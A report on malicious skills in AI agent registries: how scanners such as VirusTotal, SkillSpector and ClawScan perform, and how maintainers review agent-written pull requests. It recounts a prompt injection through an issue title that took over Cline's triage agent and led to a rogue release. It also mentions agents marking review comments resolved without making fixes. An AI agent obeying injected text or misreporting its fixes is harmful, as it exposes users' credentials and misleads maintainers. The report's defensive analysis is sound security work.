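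These percentages are less precise than the sample sizes suggest, because listings from the same publisher are likely to resemble one another. Pandey and colleagues' sample included 266 listings from one publisher, so they don't give a margin of error for their overall rates. Counts of separate publishers or campaigns would help, but most studies report only the number of skills.

### Skills are not installs

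A malicious skill does harm only if someone installs it, so the number of malicious skills does not measure the harm they cause. JFrog makes this point about npm packages. One campaign leaked 83,000 passwords and keys with eight packages, while another published about 80,000 packages that carried nothing directly harmful to users.

Skills on skills.sh average about 280 installs each. If 1% of them were malicious but had only five installs each, about one install in 5,600 would be of a malicious skill. But the 375 most popular skills average about 460,000 installs each, so one malicious skill among them could do more damage than thousands of obscure ones.

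A skill's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of skills in the least-downloaded group they sampled and 2.0% in the most-downloaded group. They found no trend on skillsmp.com, where they measured popularity by GitHub stars. They also deliberately excluded the most popular skills, which matter most, so their results can't show whether those are safer. Attackers can also inflate download counts, and Snyk saw many malicious skills reach significant download numbers before they were removed.

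### What a maintainer can infer about an average skill

Between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred skills in a public registry are probably malicious, depending on the registry, the month and whether attack tools count as malicious. The rate on ClawHub was much higher in early February 2026. Someone who installs 20 skills at random has about a 6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if the rate is 0.3%, and about a 46% chance if it is 3%. Real users don't pick at random, so their risk could be higher or lower.

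A skill is much more likely to be unsafe in some lesser way than to be malicious. Depending on the definition, between a quarter and a half of skills have a weakness or enough access to deserve attention. A maintainer who checks only for malicious intent will miss most of these. Treating every flag as proof of malice would also be a mistake, because in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, only one in 27 of the skills that the first search flagged turned out to be malicious.

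Nobody has published the share of installs that involve malicious skills or the number of people harmed. There is also no large random sample of ClawHub skills that people have read and labelled, which would show how far off the automated counts are. Those counts could be too low as well as too high, since Guo and colleagues found that both Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal missed more than 70% of known malicious skills. Koc and colleagues suggest adding human labels to a future version of their ClawHub data but do not commit to it. Most of the studies examined each skill only once, so they cannot show how often a harmless skill becomes malicious in a later update. The counts also exclude companies' private collections.

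## What can automatic scanning decide, and what does it miss?

A registry that receives hundreds of new skills a day has to automate most of its checks. Scanners are good at recognising known malware. They are much worse at judging whether a skill's behaviour is justified, because a legitimate skill and an attack can contain the same command. For example, the same upload script could back up a user's files or steal them, depending on whether the user wanted the upload.

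### From upload to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub began with a single scanner, VirusTotal. Under rules that OpenClaw announced in February 2026, the registry automatically approved skills that VirusTotal classified as benign, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. This dealt with skills that contained known malware. It did little about a skill that claims to summarise the user's logs but sends them to a stranger, or a well-meant skill that steers the agent towards a command that can wipe a live system, both of which OpenClaw gives as examples of risks that a virus scanner can't catch.

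OpenClaw first responded by having Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, check each skill for such risks. By the end of May, this check was the last step in a longer process that Koc and colleagues describe. A publisher uploads a folder or links to its source, and ClawHub runs three scanners on it.

Static analysis searches a skill's text and code for risky patterns without running anything, but it cannot determine why a pattern is there. Its most common findings in May were dangerous commands (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials from the computer's settings (1,298) and passwords or keys written into the files (1,219).

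VirusTotal checks the files against about 70 antivirus engines and against services that track malicious web addresses. It works best on known malware and is weak at detecting harmful instructions written in ordinary English.

*SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, concentrates on a skill's instructions and stated capabilities. It checks for 64 patterns in 16 categories. A first stage matches patterns, and an optional second stage uses a language model to consider the context and remove false alarms. Each critical finding adds 50 points to the skill's score, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. The total rises by 30% if the skill contains executable scripts. The maximum score is 100, and SkillSpector recommends against installing any skill that scores above 50.

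These points measure how alarming a pattern looks, which is a poor guide to intent. The office manager's minutes skill requests more access than it needs. That is a low-severity finding worth 5 points, so with no other findings the skill would count as safe. A script that starts another program, as many harmless scripts do, gets 25 points plus 30%, which is enough for a "caution".

ClawScan then gives all three sets of results to a Codex agent running GPT-5.5, along with the skill's files, origin and moderation history. The agent judges whether the skill's name, description, permissions and contents fit together. A powerful skill can still pass if its powers are disclosed and it needs them for its purpose. Publishers could add a note explaining unusual behaviour, but according to the mid-May version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub treated the note as context rather than proof. The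 agent produces a verdict and a "Skill Card", which tells users who published the skill and what it can do.

The model often overrides the scanners' results. A skill called granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, but ClawScan labelled it clean because the skill did this openly. ClawScan labelled another skill suspicious rather than malicious, despite 173 SkillSpector findings.

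### What changed between May and November

| Part | What it examines | End of May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code | Evidence for the verdict | Missing from the user guide, but present in internal tests |
| VirusTotal | Known malware and bad addresses | Evidence for the verdict | No longer listed |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities | Evidence for the verdict | Evidence for the verdict |
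| A.I.G | Weaknesses in agent instructions | Not yet in use | Evidence for the verdict |
| ClawScan | All of the evidence, plus origin and context | Gives the verdict | Gives the verdict |

A.I.G comes from Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It cannot block a skill by itself. It also cannot read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them.

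The loss of VirusTotal could matter more than the addition of A.I.G. In June, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still included a VirusTotal section on each skill's audit page, with counts such as "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean". The September version kept that section and added A.I.G. By 25 November the VirusTotal section was gone, and *Security Audits* gives no reason.

ClawHub may have stopped relying on VirusTotal earlier. OpenClaw's open-source tool ClawScan includes a saved configuration that is supposed to match the live registry. The instructions for the first release, in June, called for a VirusTotal key, but by 17 July the configuration contained only SkillSpector, static analysis and GPT-5.5, according to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026). ClawHub may also still check files with VirusTotal but no longer display the results. If it has stopped using VirusTotal, it has given up the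 scanner that flagged 150 of the 206 skills labelled malicious in May. SkillSpector has some malware signatures, but NVIDIA warns that it cannot analyse compiled or encrypted code.

### Audit status and risk level

ClawHub shows users two separate ratings. One is the audit status, which indicates how they should react. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means users should read the findings first, "Warn" means they should take extra care, and "Malicious" means they should not install the item. "Pending" means there is no result yet, and "Error" means the audit failed.

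The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much damage the skill could do with the access it has. In OpenClaw's example, a skill for publishing content might be marked "Review" with medium risk because it can act through the user's account, and this rating doesn't imply bad intent.

The public summary leaves out findings that ClawHub has low confidence in, so a skill can get a "Pass" even if a scanner found something. OpenClaw tells users that a "Pass" does not replace their own judgement, especially for skills that can run commands or edit data.

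### Three scanners that rarely agree

The three scanners mostly flagged different skills, although Koc and colleagues, who include staff of OpenClaw and NVIDIA, had expected them to flag mostly the same ones. In the snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May, 35,600 had at least one flag. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69% of all skills in the snapshot, were flagged by all three.

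The paper measures overlap with Jaccard agreement, the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, SkillSpector flagged 32,856, and 3,286 were on both lists. Adding the two totals counts those 3,286 twice, so the calculation subtracts them once:

3,286 / (5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286) = 3,286 / 34,795 = 0.094

A score of 1 would mean identical lists. The other two pairs scored 0.104 and 0.065.

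The score is low partly because SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if its list had included every skill on VirusTotal's, the score would have been only 0.16. It is more informative to compare the overlap with chance. Two scanners that flagged these numbers of skills at random would share about 2,545, and the real overlap was 3,286, about 29% more. A flag from one scanner is therefore only weak evidence that the other flagged the same skill.

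The scanners' share of flags also reversed between suspicious and malicious skills:

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each scanner examines. Malware is usually in files, where antivirus engines look, while excessive access and poor disclosure show up in the instructions. The 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged were labeled using other evidence, such as their origin. For example, a browser-automation skill openly advertised ways around bot detection, which makes it a tool for abusing websites regardless of whether it harms the person who installs it.

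This explanation is reasonable for VirusTotal but incomplete for SkillSpector, which flagged malicious skills far less often than clean ones. A scanner that merely failed to detect malware would flag both at similar rates. Some of the 206 skills may have had no SkillSpector result, since the paper describes most of them as outside the scanner's resolved results. Many malicious skills are also nearly empty, which leaves little text to analyse.

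The verdicts are automated, so the figures show how often the programs agree but not which one is right. ClawScan also received VirusTotal's results before giving its verdict, so the 72.8% does not independently confirm either. The snapshot includes skills that people had verified as malicious, but the published data omits those labels. Koc and colleagues add that a different model could move the line between clean and suspicious.

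Scanners also disagree about skills outside ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. A single scanner's results can also change over time. The same team found that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned by March, but by the end of May the figure was 8%. The registry had grown several-fold in that time, and either VirusTotal or ClawHub may also have changed how it classified results.

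### Most alarms are false when malicious skills are rare

A scanner's recall is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. A registry's reviewers also need to know what share of flags are correct, which depends on both rates and on how common malicious skills are.

Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If we assume for simplicity that the other 98,223 are harmless, a hypothetical scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 141 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 4,911 harmless ones. About 2.8% of its 5,052 flags would be correct.

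The scanner is working as intended, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones. Five per cent of the harmless skills is far more than 90% of the malicious ones. If 3% of the skills were malicious, as may have been true of some registries at bad moments, 36% of the same scanner's flags would be right. At the lower rate, half of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged about one harmless skill in 700.

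Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss most malicious skills. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills labelled malicious on ClawHub, so a rule that required both SkillSpector and VirusTotal to flag a skill would have missed more than nine in ten.

### How scanners do on known malicious skills

Measuring recall requires skills already known to be malicious. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 of them for MalSkillBench. Most (3,214) were copies of ordinary skills into which a language model had inserted attacks. The team had an agent use each copy in an isolated container and kept only those that triggered the intended attack. Another 703 were real malicious skills from ClawHub, and 27 came from scanners' own test files. For comparison, the team used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which it assumed were benign.

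| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 | Recall, 703 real skills | False alarms among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal missed more than 70% of the whole benchmark but did very well on the 703 real skills, because 609 of them delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite, and it caught 99.3% of those 609. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. The high miss rate on the whole benchmark is therefore better evidence of how VirusTotal handles attacks that criminals could use than of how it handles those they have mostly used so far.

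Even the figure for real skills may overstate how well VirusTotal detects malware, because the team found those skills by starting from public reports, and antivirus companies had had time to add the malware to their records. The number of false alarms was also low partly because the 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's checks, which included VirusTotal.

The full version of a scanner from the software company Sentry had the highest recall, at 98.4%, but it wrongly flagged 937 of the harmless skills. It caught 99.8% of attacks in code and 97.6% of attacks made purely of instructions. Other scanners did markedly worse on instructions. A.I.G caught 99.2% of the code attacks but only 74.8% of the instruction attacks, and it recognised barely a third of the skills that inserted biased or false content into an agent's answers. Such instructions look normal because harmless skills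 also tell the agent what role to play and how to answer.

Tools borrowed from other fields did worse. One prompt-injection detector flagged every skill in the benchmark, good or bad.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) tested scanners on the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 benign ones. SkillSpector with a language model flagged 20.9% of the malicious skills and 20.7% of the benign ones, so a flagged skill was hardly more likely to be malicious than an unflagged one. The test used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, after the researchers' usual one failed to run reliably, and a stronger model might do better. But SkillSpector's pattern-matching stage, which uses no model, also did poorly, flagging 15.9% of the malicious skills and 13.7% of the benign ones. On a different benchmark, the same stage flagged 86.7% of malicious skills and 27.9% of benign ones.

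A.I.G did much better, catching 87.3% of the 157 malicious skills with a false-alarm rate of 16.7%. Across all 98,380 skills, those rates would produce about 137 correct flags and 16,400 wrong ones. This supports ClawHub's decision to use A.I.G as evidence for ClawScan rather than as the final verdict. No one has published a comparable test of ClawScan's own final verdict against human labels, which is the result a ClawHub user would most want.

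The choice of model affects these scores. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) warned that scanners that use language models can give quite different results when the model changes. On MalSkillBench, the lab's own scanner, A.I.G, had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% in Guo and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4-mini and 23.0% in Ou and colleagues' test with a small local model. The two teams may also have used different versions of the scanner.

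Tencent Zhuque Lab and a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, with 5,520 cases. On a subset of 556, the lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* gives A.I.G a recall of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6% when it runs on the model DeepSeek v4 Flash. Ou and colleagues measured a recall of 90.2% and a false-alarm rate of 23.7% on most of the full set with their smaller model. The better results come from Tencent, which makes the scanner and helped build the benchmark, but a stronger model could explain much of the gap.

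OpenClaw's maintainers also use a subset of SkillTrustBench to decide whether a proposed change to ClawHub's scanning is an improvement. This guards against changes that obviously make scanning worse, but it could also encourage them to tune the pipeline to a public set of examples that attackers can study.

### Purpose and surrounding code

Scanners make fewer mistakes when they check a skill's code against its purpose. Ou and colleagues built their scanner, SKILLLITE, around this idea. Fixed rules first collect everything in the skill that could matter for security, such as commands and network addresses. A small language model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities the task should need. The scanner then attaches the surrounding code to each finding, and the model checks whether the skill's purpose explains it. For example, network access makes more sense for a skill that deploys websites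 than for one that formats documents.

On SkillTrustBench, SKILLLITE caught 96.1% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5.0% of benign ones. Without the step that works out each skill's purpose, it caught only 29.2%. On the 157 real skills, the full version caught 73.7%, fewer than A.I.G, but its false-alarm rate was 4.8%. The researchers were testing their own tool, and one of them, Guo, also led the work on MalSkillBench. The skills it missed often behaved consistently with their stated purpose. Attackers write that statement themselves, so someone who wants to steal mailbox passwords can present the malicious skill as an email tool.

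The project around a skill is harder to fake than the skill's description. Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with their GitHub repositories, using a language model to assess whether each skill fit its repository and whether the repository itself looked malicious. They gave the model parts of each README and up to three code files. They combined its assessment with a score for the project's age, activity and popularity, weighted at 30% of the total.

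About 72% of the flagged skills were at least moderately close to their repository's subject. Only 121 of 2,887 (4.2%) had a low combined score, and the 15 mentioned earlier were still suspicious at the end. The context came mostly from the text and code, because the flagged projects looked similar in age and popularity to a random set.

This check cost just under one cent per skill, or about a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse text it had already processed. Checking a million skills would cost around $9,700 at the higher price.

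The study shows that context can clear many alarms. It could not measure how many malicious skills context would clear by mistake, because the sample contained no known malicious skills. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Reviewers trying to catch a malicious skill added to a legitimate project might do better to start with the 121 weak matches than with the 15 suspicious repositories.

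### What lies outside the scanners' view

ClawHub audits the files a publisher submits. If a skill fetches material from a website, as money-radar fetched its list of financial products, the scanners can check the address but not what the site will return next month. Money-radar's instructions were also in Chinese, and NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English. SkillSpector cannot read text in images either.

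Large skills are also a problem for scanners, as with the padded skill that Unit 42 reported. In November, OpenClaw was preparing tests on skills with 175 and 290 files, and one check was limited to 128 files. OpenClaw marks results that hit this limit as partial, which is safer than treating them as clean.

Running a skill in a sandbox reveals more than reading it. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate method, though it is resource-intensive for a whole registry. It works best on code attacks. In Guo and colleagues' test runs, a typical code attack left seven pieces of evidence, such as a connection to the attacker's address. Attacks that only changed the agent's role or answers left no such traces, so the team had to rely on a language model to interpret what the agent wrote.

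### Blocking, ranking and informing

Automatic blocking makes sense where the evidence is specific, such as a file that matches known malware. A scanner's flag without such evidence is too weak to justify blocking. If ClawHub had blocked everything VirusTotal flagged in May, it would have removed 5,225 skills, of which ClawScan classified 150 as malicious and 1,847 as clean. Blocking on SkillSpector's flags would have removed nearly half the registry.

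A company checking its own skills can be stricter. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends holding back a release with any critical or high-severity finding until someone fixes it or formally accepts the risk. False alarms are easier to resolve inside a company than on a public registry, where they could get a stranger's skill delisted, because the author is a colleague who can explain the code or correct the description.

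Scanners are more useful for deciding what people should read first. Reading all 98,380 skills in the earlier example would take about 16,400 hours at ten minutes each. Reading only the 5,052 skills that the hypothetical scanner flagged would take about 840 hours and uncover 141 of the 157 malicious skills, or about one in 36. The 16 malicious skills that the scanner missed would stay available until someone found them another way.

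Scan results can also help users decide, if warnings are rare and specific enough to be worth reading. In May, ClawScan labelled more than a third of ClawHub "suspicious", and studies that Koc and colleagues cite found that software developers routinely ignore warnings from code-checking tools. The current audit page separates "Review" from "Warn" and gives a reason and the relevant passage for most findings. A note that the minutes skill can read the whole mailbox would be more useful than the word "suspicious", because the user knows whether the skill needs that access.

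## How do maintainers review code offered to the framework itself?

A framework's maintainers have to read a pull request and decide whether to accept it, because an accepted change goes to every user. They can't publish it with a warning and leave the decision to the user, as a registry can with a doubtful skill. Review has become harder now that coding agents write changes faster than people can read them.

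In *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, Bathija (2026) reports that OpenClaw received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so he has good data but also a commercial interest in the problem. The share that maintainers accepted fell from about 48% to under 9.3%, but the number they accepted may have risen from about one a week to about 300. Most of the extra work came from the 3,000 or so a week that they did not accept. One contributor opened 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them.

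Many of the submissions were near-duplicates. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search service to OpenClaw, and six fixed the same bug. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the developer spf13 describes leaving Google's coding agent Jules running on two of his projects during a cruise and coming home to more than 120 pull requests containing about five distinct changes. The duplicates still took time because he had to check each one before closing it.

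AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests in May 2026, according to *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, GitHub's interview with AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, Nicholas Tindle. Agents, including OpenClaw and AutoGPT's internal tools, had written many of them.

OpenClaw's contribution guide names 23 maintainers, four of whom list security among their areas. If they divided 3,400 pull requests a week evenly and spent ten minutes on each, every maintainer would spend about 25 hours a week on review. Some of them work for other organisations.

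### Fewer and smaller pull requests

The simplest way to reduce this work is to refuse whole categories of change. In its statement of plans, as of May 2026, OpenClaw directs new skills to ClawHub and asks developers to host and maintain optional plugins in their own repositories. Maintainers can label a request that adds a skill or third-party extension, and OpenClaw's automation then posts an explanation and closes the request.

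A smaller core means less code that every user must trust, but rejected additions move to the registry, where a person may never review them. OpenClaw prefers plugins that only bundle skills, MCP servers and settings, because they have better security boundaries than code plugins.

OpenClaw also limits the size of pull requests. Each should cover one topic, and maintainers review those above about 5,000 changed lines only in exceptional circumstances. According to OpenClaw, its review bot, ClawSweeper, proposes closing any pull request above 50,000 lines before a model reads it, though maintainers can grant an exemption. These limits save reviewers' attention but do little to stop a careful attacker, who may need only three lines, as in the altered presentation skill.

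Maintainers also limit how many pull requests a contributor can have open. Koc added a rule to OpenClaw that closes a new pull request if its author has more than ten open and isn't a maintainer. In June, GitHub introduced a built-in version for all projects, which *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (GitHub, 2026) describes. Drafts don't count towards the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them permission to change code. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In the same article, Tindle said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again".

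A limit on open pull requests need not bother regular contributors. SciPy, a scientific computing library, set its limit at seven. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni knew of no harm from the limit, but guessed that SciPy had never had the problem badly. A limit in one repository doesn't stop an account from sending changes to hundreds of others, and GitHub was still exploring controls for that.

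### AutoGPT's gates

AutoGPT first tried improving its written guidelines, including a wiki, but this made no difference because contributors' agents didn't read them. The project then put instructions where agents would find them, in AGENTS.md files beside the code and in skills stored in the repository. It also added a series of checks that contributions must pass.

The first is a template for describing the change. AutoGPT's instructions warn agents that the team will close pull requests that don't follow it. The team built a program to close them automatically but never needed to run it, because agents complied once they had read the warning. People followed the template less consistently, and Tindle takes a badly completed one as a sign that the author is probably human, and is kinder about it.

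The template next requires a test plan. Its wording mentions testing the pull request, and as the contributor's agent fills in the plan, that phrase causes it to load a skill that starts the application and tries the change. This works because agents tend to act on the text they find, which is also why malicious skills work.

The third gate is test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run. AutoGPT requires at least 80% for its backend. GitHub won't allow a merge below that minimum, so an agent that checks back a few minutes later finds the pull request blocked and writes the missing tests.

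The fourth is a contributor licence agreement, which sets the legal terms on which the project may use the code. To sign it, contributors must log in to GitHub through a browser on a separate site. Agents are bad at this, and most maintainers don't want to give an agent a logged-in browser with broad access to their account. AutoGPT closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week, but the contributor can reopen it after signing. The requirement relies as much on people's reluctance to give agents that access as on technical difficulty, so someone whose agent already controls a logged-in browser could meet it without reading anything.

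The last gate is meant to stop agents from marking a reviewer's comments as resolved without changing anything. The contributor must fix the problem, commit the change and reply with the commit's full identifier before closing the discussion. Replying "Acknowledged" doesn't count, and neither does citing a commit that doesn't change the criticised line.

AutoGPT also switched off an agent that read the results of failed automated checks and posted comments explaining what had broken. The first version required a broad credential inside the automated workflow, which the team avoided by changing to GitHub's Copilot. But AutoGPT's checks fail often, and the constant comments were almost as annoying as the failures. The team also has an expensive test system that runs the whole application and has eight agents examine the change, which it now uses only for very small or very large pull requests.

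Tindle says AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, although many don't fit the project's plans. He gives no before-and-after figures. The gates also mostly check whether a change works, and code with a backdoor can work and have 80% test coverage.

OpenClaw relies more on evidence of how the contributor reached the result. In its guide, the project welcomes AI-written changes but asks contributors to label them, state how thoroughly they tested them and confirm that they understand the code. Steinberger told GitHub that transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent are "incredibly valuable", and that screenshots can show that the contributor tested the change. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.MD* also has a standard form for proof, with fields for the environment tested, the exact steps and what the contributor did not test.

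This helps if contributors are honest, but they can have an agent invent the transcript. Many don't even disclose that they used AI. Vanderose's (2026) *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output.

### Reviewing by risk

A change to login code needs stricter review than a spelling correction. GitHub lets a project list owners for particular files, and OpenClaw uses the list to protect security code. Contributors must not edit those files unless a listed owner asked for the change or is already reviewing it with them. OpenClaw also treats lockfiles as security-sensitive. These files record the exact versions of the outside code a project uses, and OpenClaw requires explicit approval for patches to that outside code. A change to default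 settings can count as risky even if every test passes, because it may break or expose existing installations.

Another agent framework, ZeroClaw, labels each pull request by size, risk and the files it touches, then routes it to the right owners, according to a copy of its *Development Guide*. It also ranks contributors by how many of their changes it has accepted, from "trusted" at five to "distinguished" at 50. A contributor's rank is weaker evidence than the files a change touches, since people can inflate their records.

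*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting all such rules in a governance manifest, a single file that both people and agents can read. The paper's prototype has four levels of risk. Documentation is low risk, tests and minor configuration are medium, and the main program logic is high. The critical level covers authentication, dependencies, security settings and the automated workflows that build and release the software.

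The risk level determines what the contributor must supply. A low-risk change may need only a short account, while a critical one needs stronger testing and a person's statement that they have inspected the change and accept responsibility for it. The contributor's agent can prepare this package, but only a maintainer can mark the review as done. Unlike OpenClaw, the proposal doesn't call for prompts or transcripts, because the researchers want to keep contributors' working process private.

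Gao and colleagues checked 50 public repositories in June 2026 and found none with a complete arrangement of this kind. Almost all had automated tests, and 58% had instruction files for agents. Only 10% had any rule for classifying a contribution's risk, and 4% specified what evidence an AI-written or high-risk change needed. The researchers chose the repositories for variety, so the percentages don't describe open source in general.

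They then had 15 people, each working with an AI agent, review five changes. For some changes the reviewers received the usual description, code and test results, and for others they also received a package based on the manifest. With the package, 37 of 38 reviews matched the project's own risk level exactly, compared with 15 of 37 without it.

The package included a risk summary, while the ordinary materials left out the project's risk rules, so reviewers without the package had to guess how the project would classify a file. The test shows that people use a risk label when they have one, but it didn't measure whether they found more bugs or caught a malicious change.

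In a second test, 15 other people had their agents prepare 45 packages. All 45 had the correct risk level and review status, and 41 passed a strict format check. Nobody changed the evidence when confirming it. The agents may have prepared it well, or people may have signed without looking closely, which would make the statement of responsibility much less meaningful.

### AI reviewers and fixed rules

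OpenClaw asks contributors who have Codex to run its review and address the findings before they open a pull request. The project then uses ClawSweeper to review the pull request. ClawSweeper must read the project's full instructions, check related code that the author didn't touch, and support its findings with evidence from the code or tests. Its review is only a proposal, and the model has no credentials to change the repository during the review. A separate step rechecks the current state of the pull request before any action is taken on it.

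OpenClaw's maintainers can also use commands to ask ClawSweeper to fix a pull request or, if the project has enabled the setting, to merge one automatically. A second bot, Clownfish, clears out old requests but passes security-sensitive reports to people.

Many projects protect their main code by requiring a second person to approve each change. Spf13 asks what that rule means if an AI wrote the change, reviewed it, or both. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI author, particularly if both use the same model, and it has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down. But he points out that for many projects the realistic alternative to AI review is no review. His Afero library had 55 pull requests waiting, and a security report had been open since June 2025 without his noticing.

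Fixed rules are more predictable. When OpenClaw's team fixes a reported vulnerability, it asks whether the same mistake could exist elsewhere or return later. For some of these mistakes, it writes rules for OpenGrep, which searches code for patterns. OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* reports 148 rules, each based on a past advisory, report or review finding. OpenGrep checks the changed lines of every pull request against these rules, so it can flag a known mistake before a reviewer sees it.

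The team accepts only precise rules, so that people keep reading the warnings. The 148 rules can find only mistakes that resemble earlier ones. The team also runs CodeQL, GitHub's tool for analysing how a program's parts and data relate to one another. CodeQL can find problems that simple patterns miss, but it is slower and harder to keep free of false alarms.

### Two attacks that bypassed review

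In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into a release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the VS Code editor, without needing a maintainer to accept a pull request. The project used a service that automatically built and tested outsiders' changes, and building a change can run its code. *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025) explains that the attacker used this to extract the service's access token for the repository.

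The token had more permissions than it should have, so the attacker could add code directly. The next release automatically included that code, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and advised customers not to automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors. AWS (2026) reported in January that it had audited all its other open-source repositories for similar mistakes.

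In the second case, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up their own AI agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and this agent could run commands while handling it, so an attacker could take control of it through text in an issue's title. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the agent had limited permissions but shared storage with the process that built nightly releases, which had access to the publishing credentials.

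The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published his findings on 9 February, then removed the helper within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no stolen data, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware.

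Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. A project can go further by keeping every job that handles outsiders' text or code away from credentials and anything a release job will later use. ClawSweeper follows part of this advice by having no write access during review. Both incidents also began with faulty build or workflow settings, which Gao and colleagues' prototype would put at the critical level. Maintainers can make such mistakes too, so reviewing only outsiders' changes would not be enough.

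### One pull request, from idea to decision

Suppose a project used both AutoGPT's and OpenClaw's gates, and a volunteer wanted to add a tool that runs build commands in a folder. The agent could run only programs on the user's list of permitted commands.

The volunteer starts with a public discussion, which OpenClaw asks for when someone proposes a new feature. A maintainer asks whether the tool could be a plugin. It can't, because it needs a change to how the core requests the user's approval. The pull request has 900 changed lines, well below the size limit, and the volunteer has only two others open.

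The agent that wrote the code fills in the template. Following the test plan, it starts the application and builds a sample project, which works. Tests cover 86% of the new code. The volunteer signs the licence agreement in a browser, attaches the agent's transcript and a screenshot, and notes that nobody has tried the tool on Windows.

The automated checks then run the volunteer's code on a machine with no publishing credentials or write access. OpenGrep finds nothing. An AI reviewer points out that a command could run forever. The volunteer's agent replies "Acknowledged", which doesn't satisfy the rule about commits, so the agent adds a time limit and cites the commit.

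The remaining flaw is that the tool checks only the first program in a command. If the user has permitted `bash`, which can run other programs, the agent could use it to start a file-deletion program that isn't on the list. The tests pass because the author tried only simple commands. OpenClaw has had this type of problem in its own approval system. One of its 148 rules might catch a close copy, but this code is written differently.

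The change touches approval code, so a security owner must also review it. She considers what a malicious web page could make the agent do with the tool, tries a command hidden inside another, and finds the flaw, which a hurried owner could have missed. The volunteer fixes it and adds a test, and the owner writes a new rule for future pull requests. The maintainers may still reject the tool because they would have to maintain it for years.

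### Keeping a way in for newcomers

Some projects have decided that reviewing outsiders' code isn't worth the effort. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports but no outside code. Since February, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). It added a similar setting for issues in June, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In November, a catalogue called Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions, though such bans are hard to enforce because few people disclose their use of AI.

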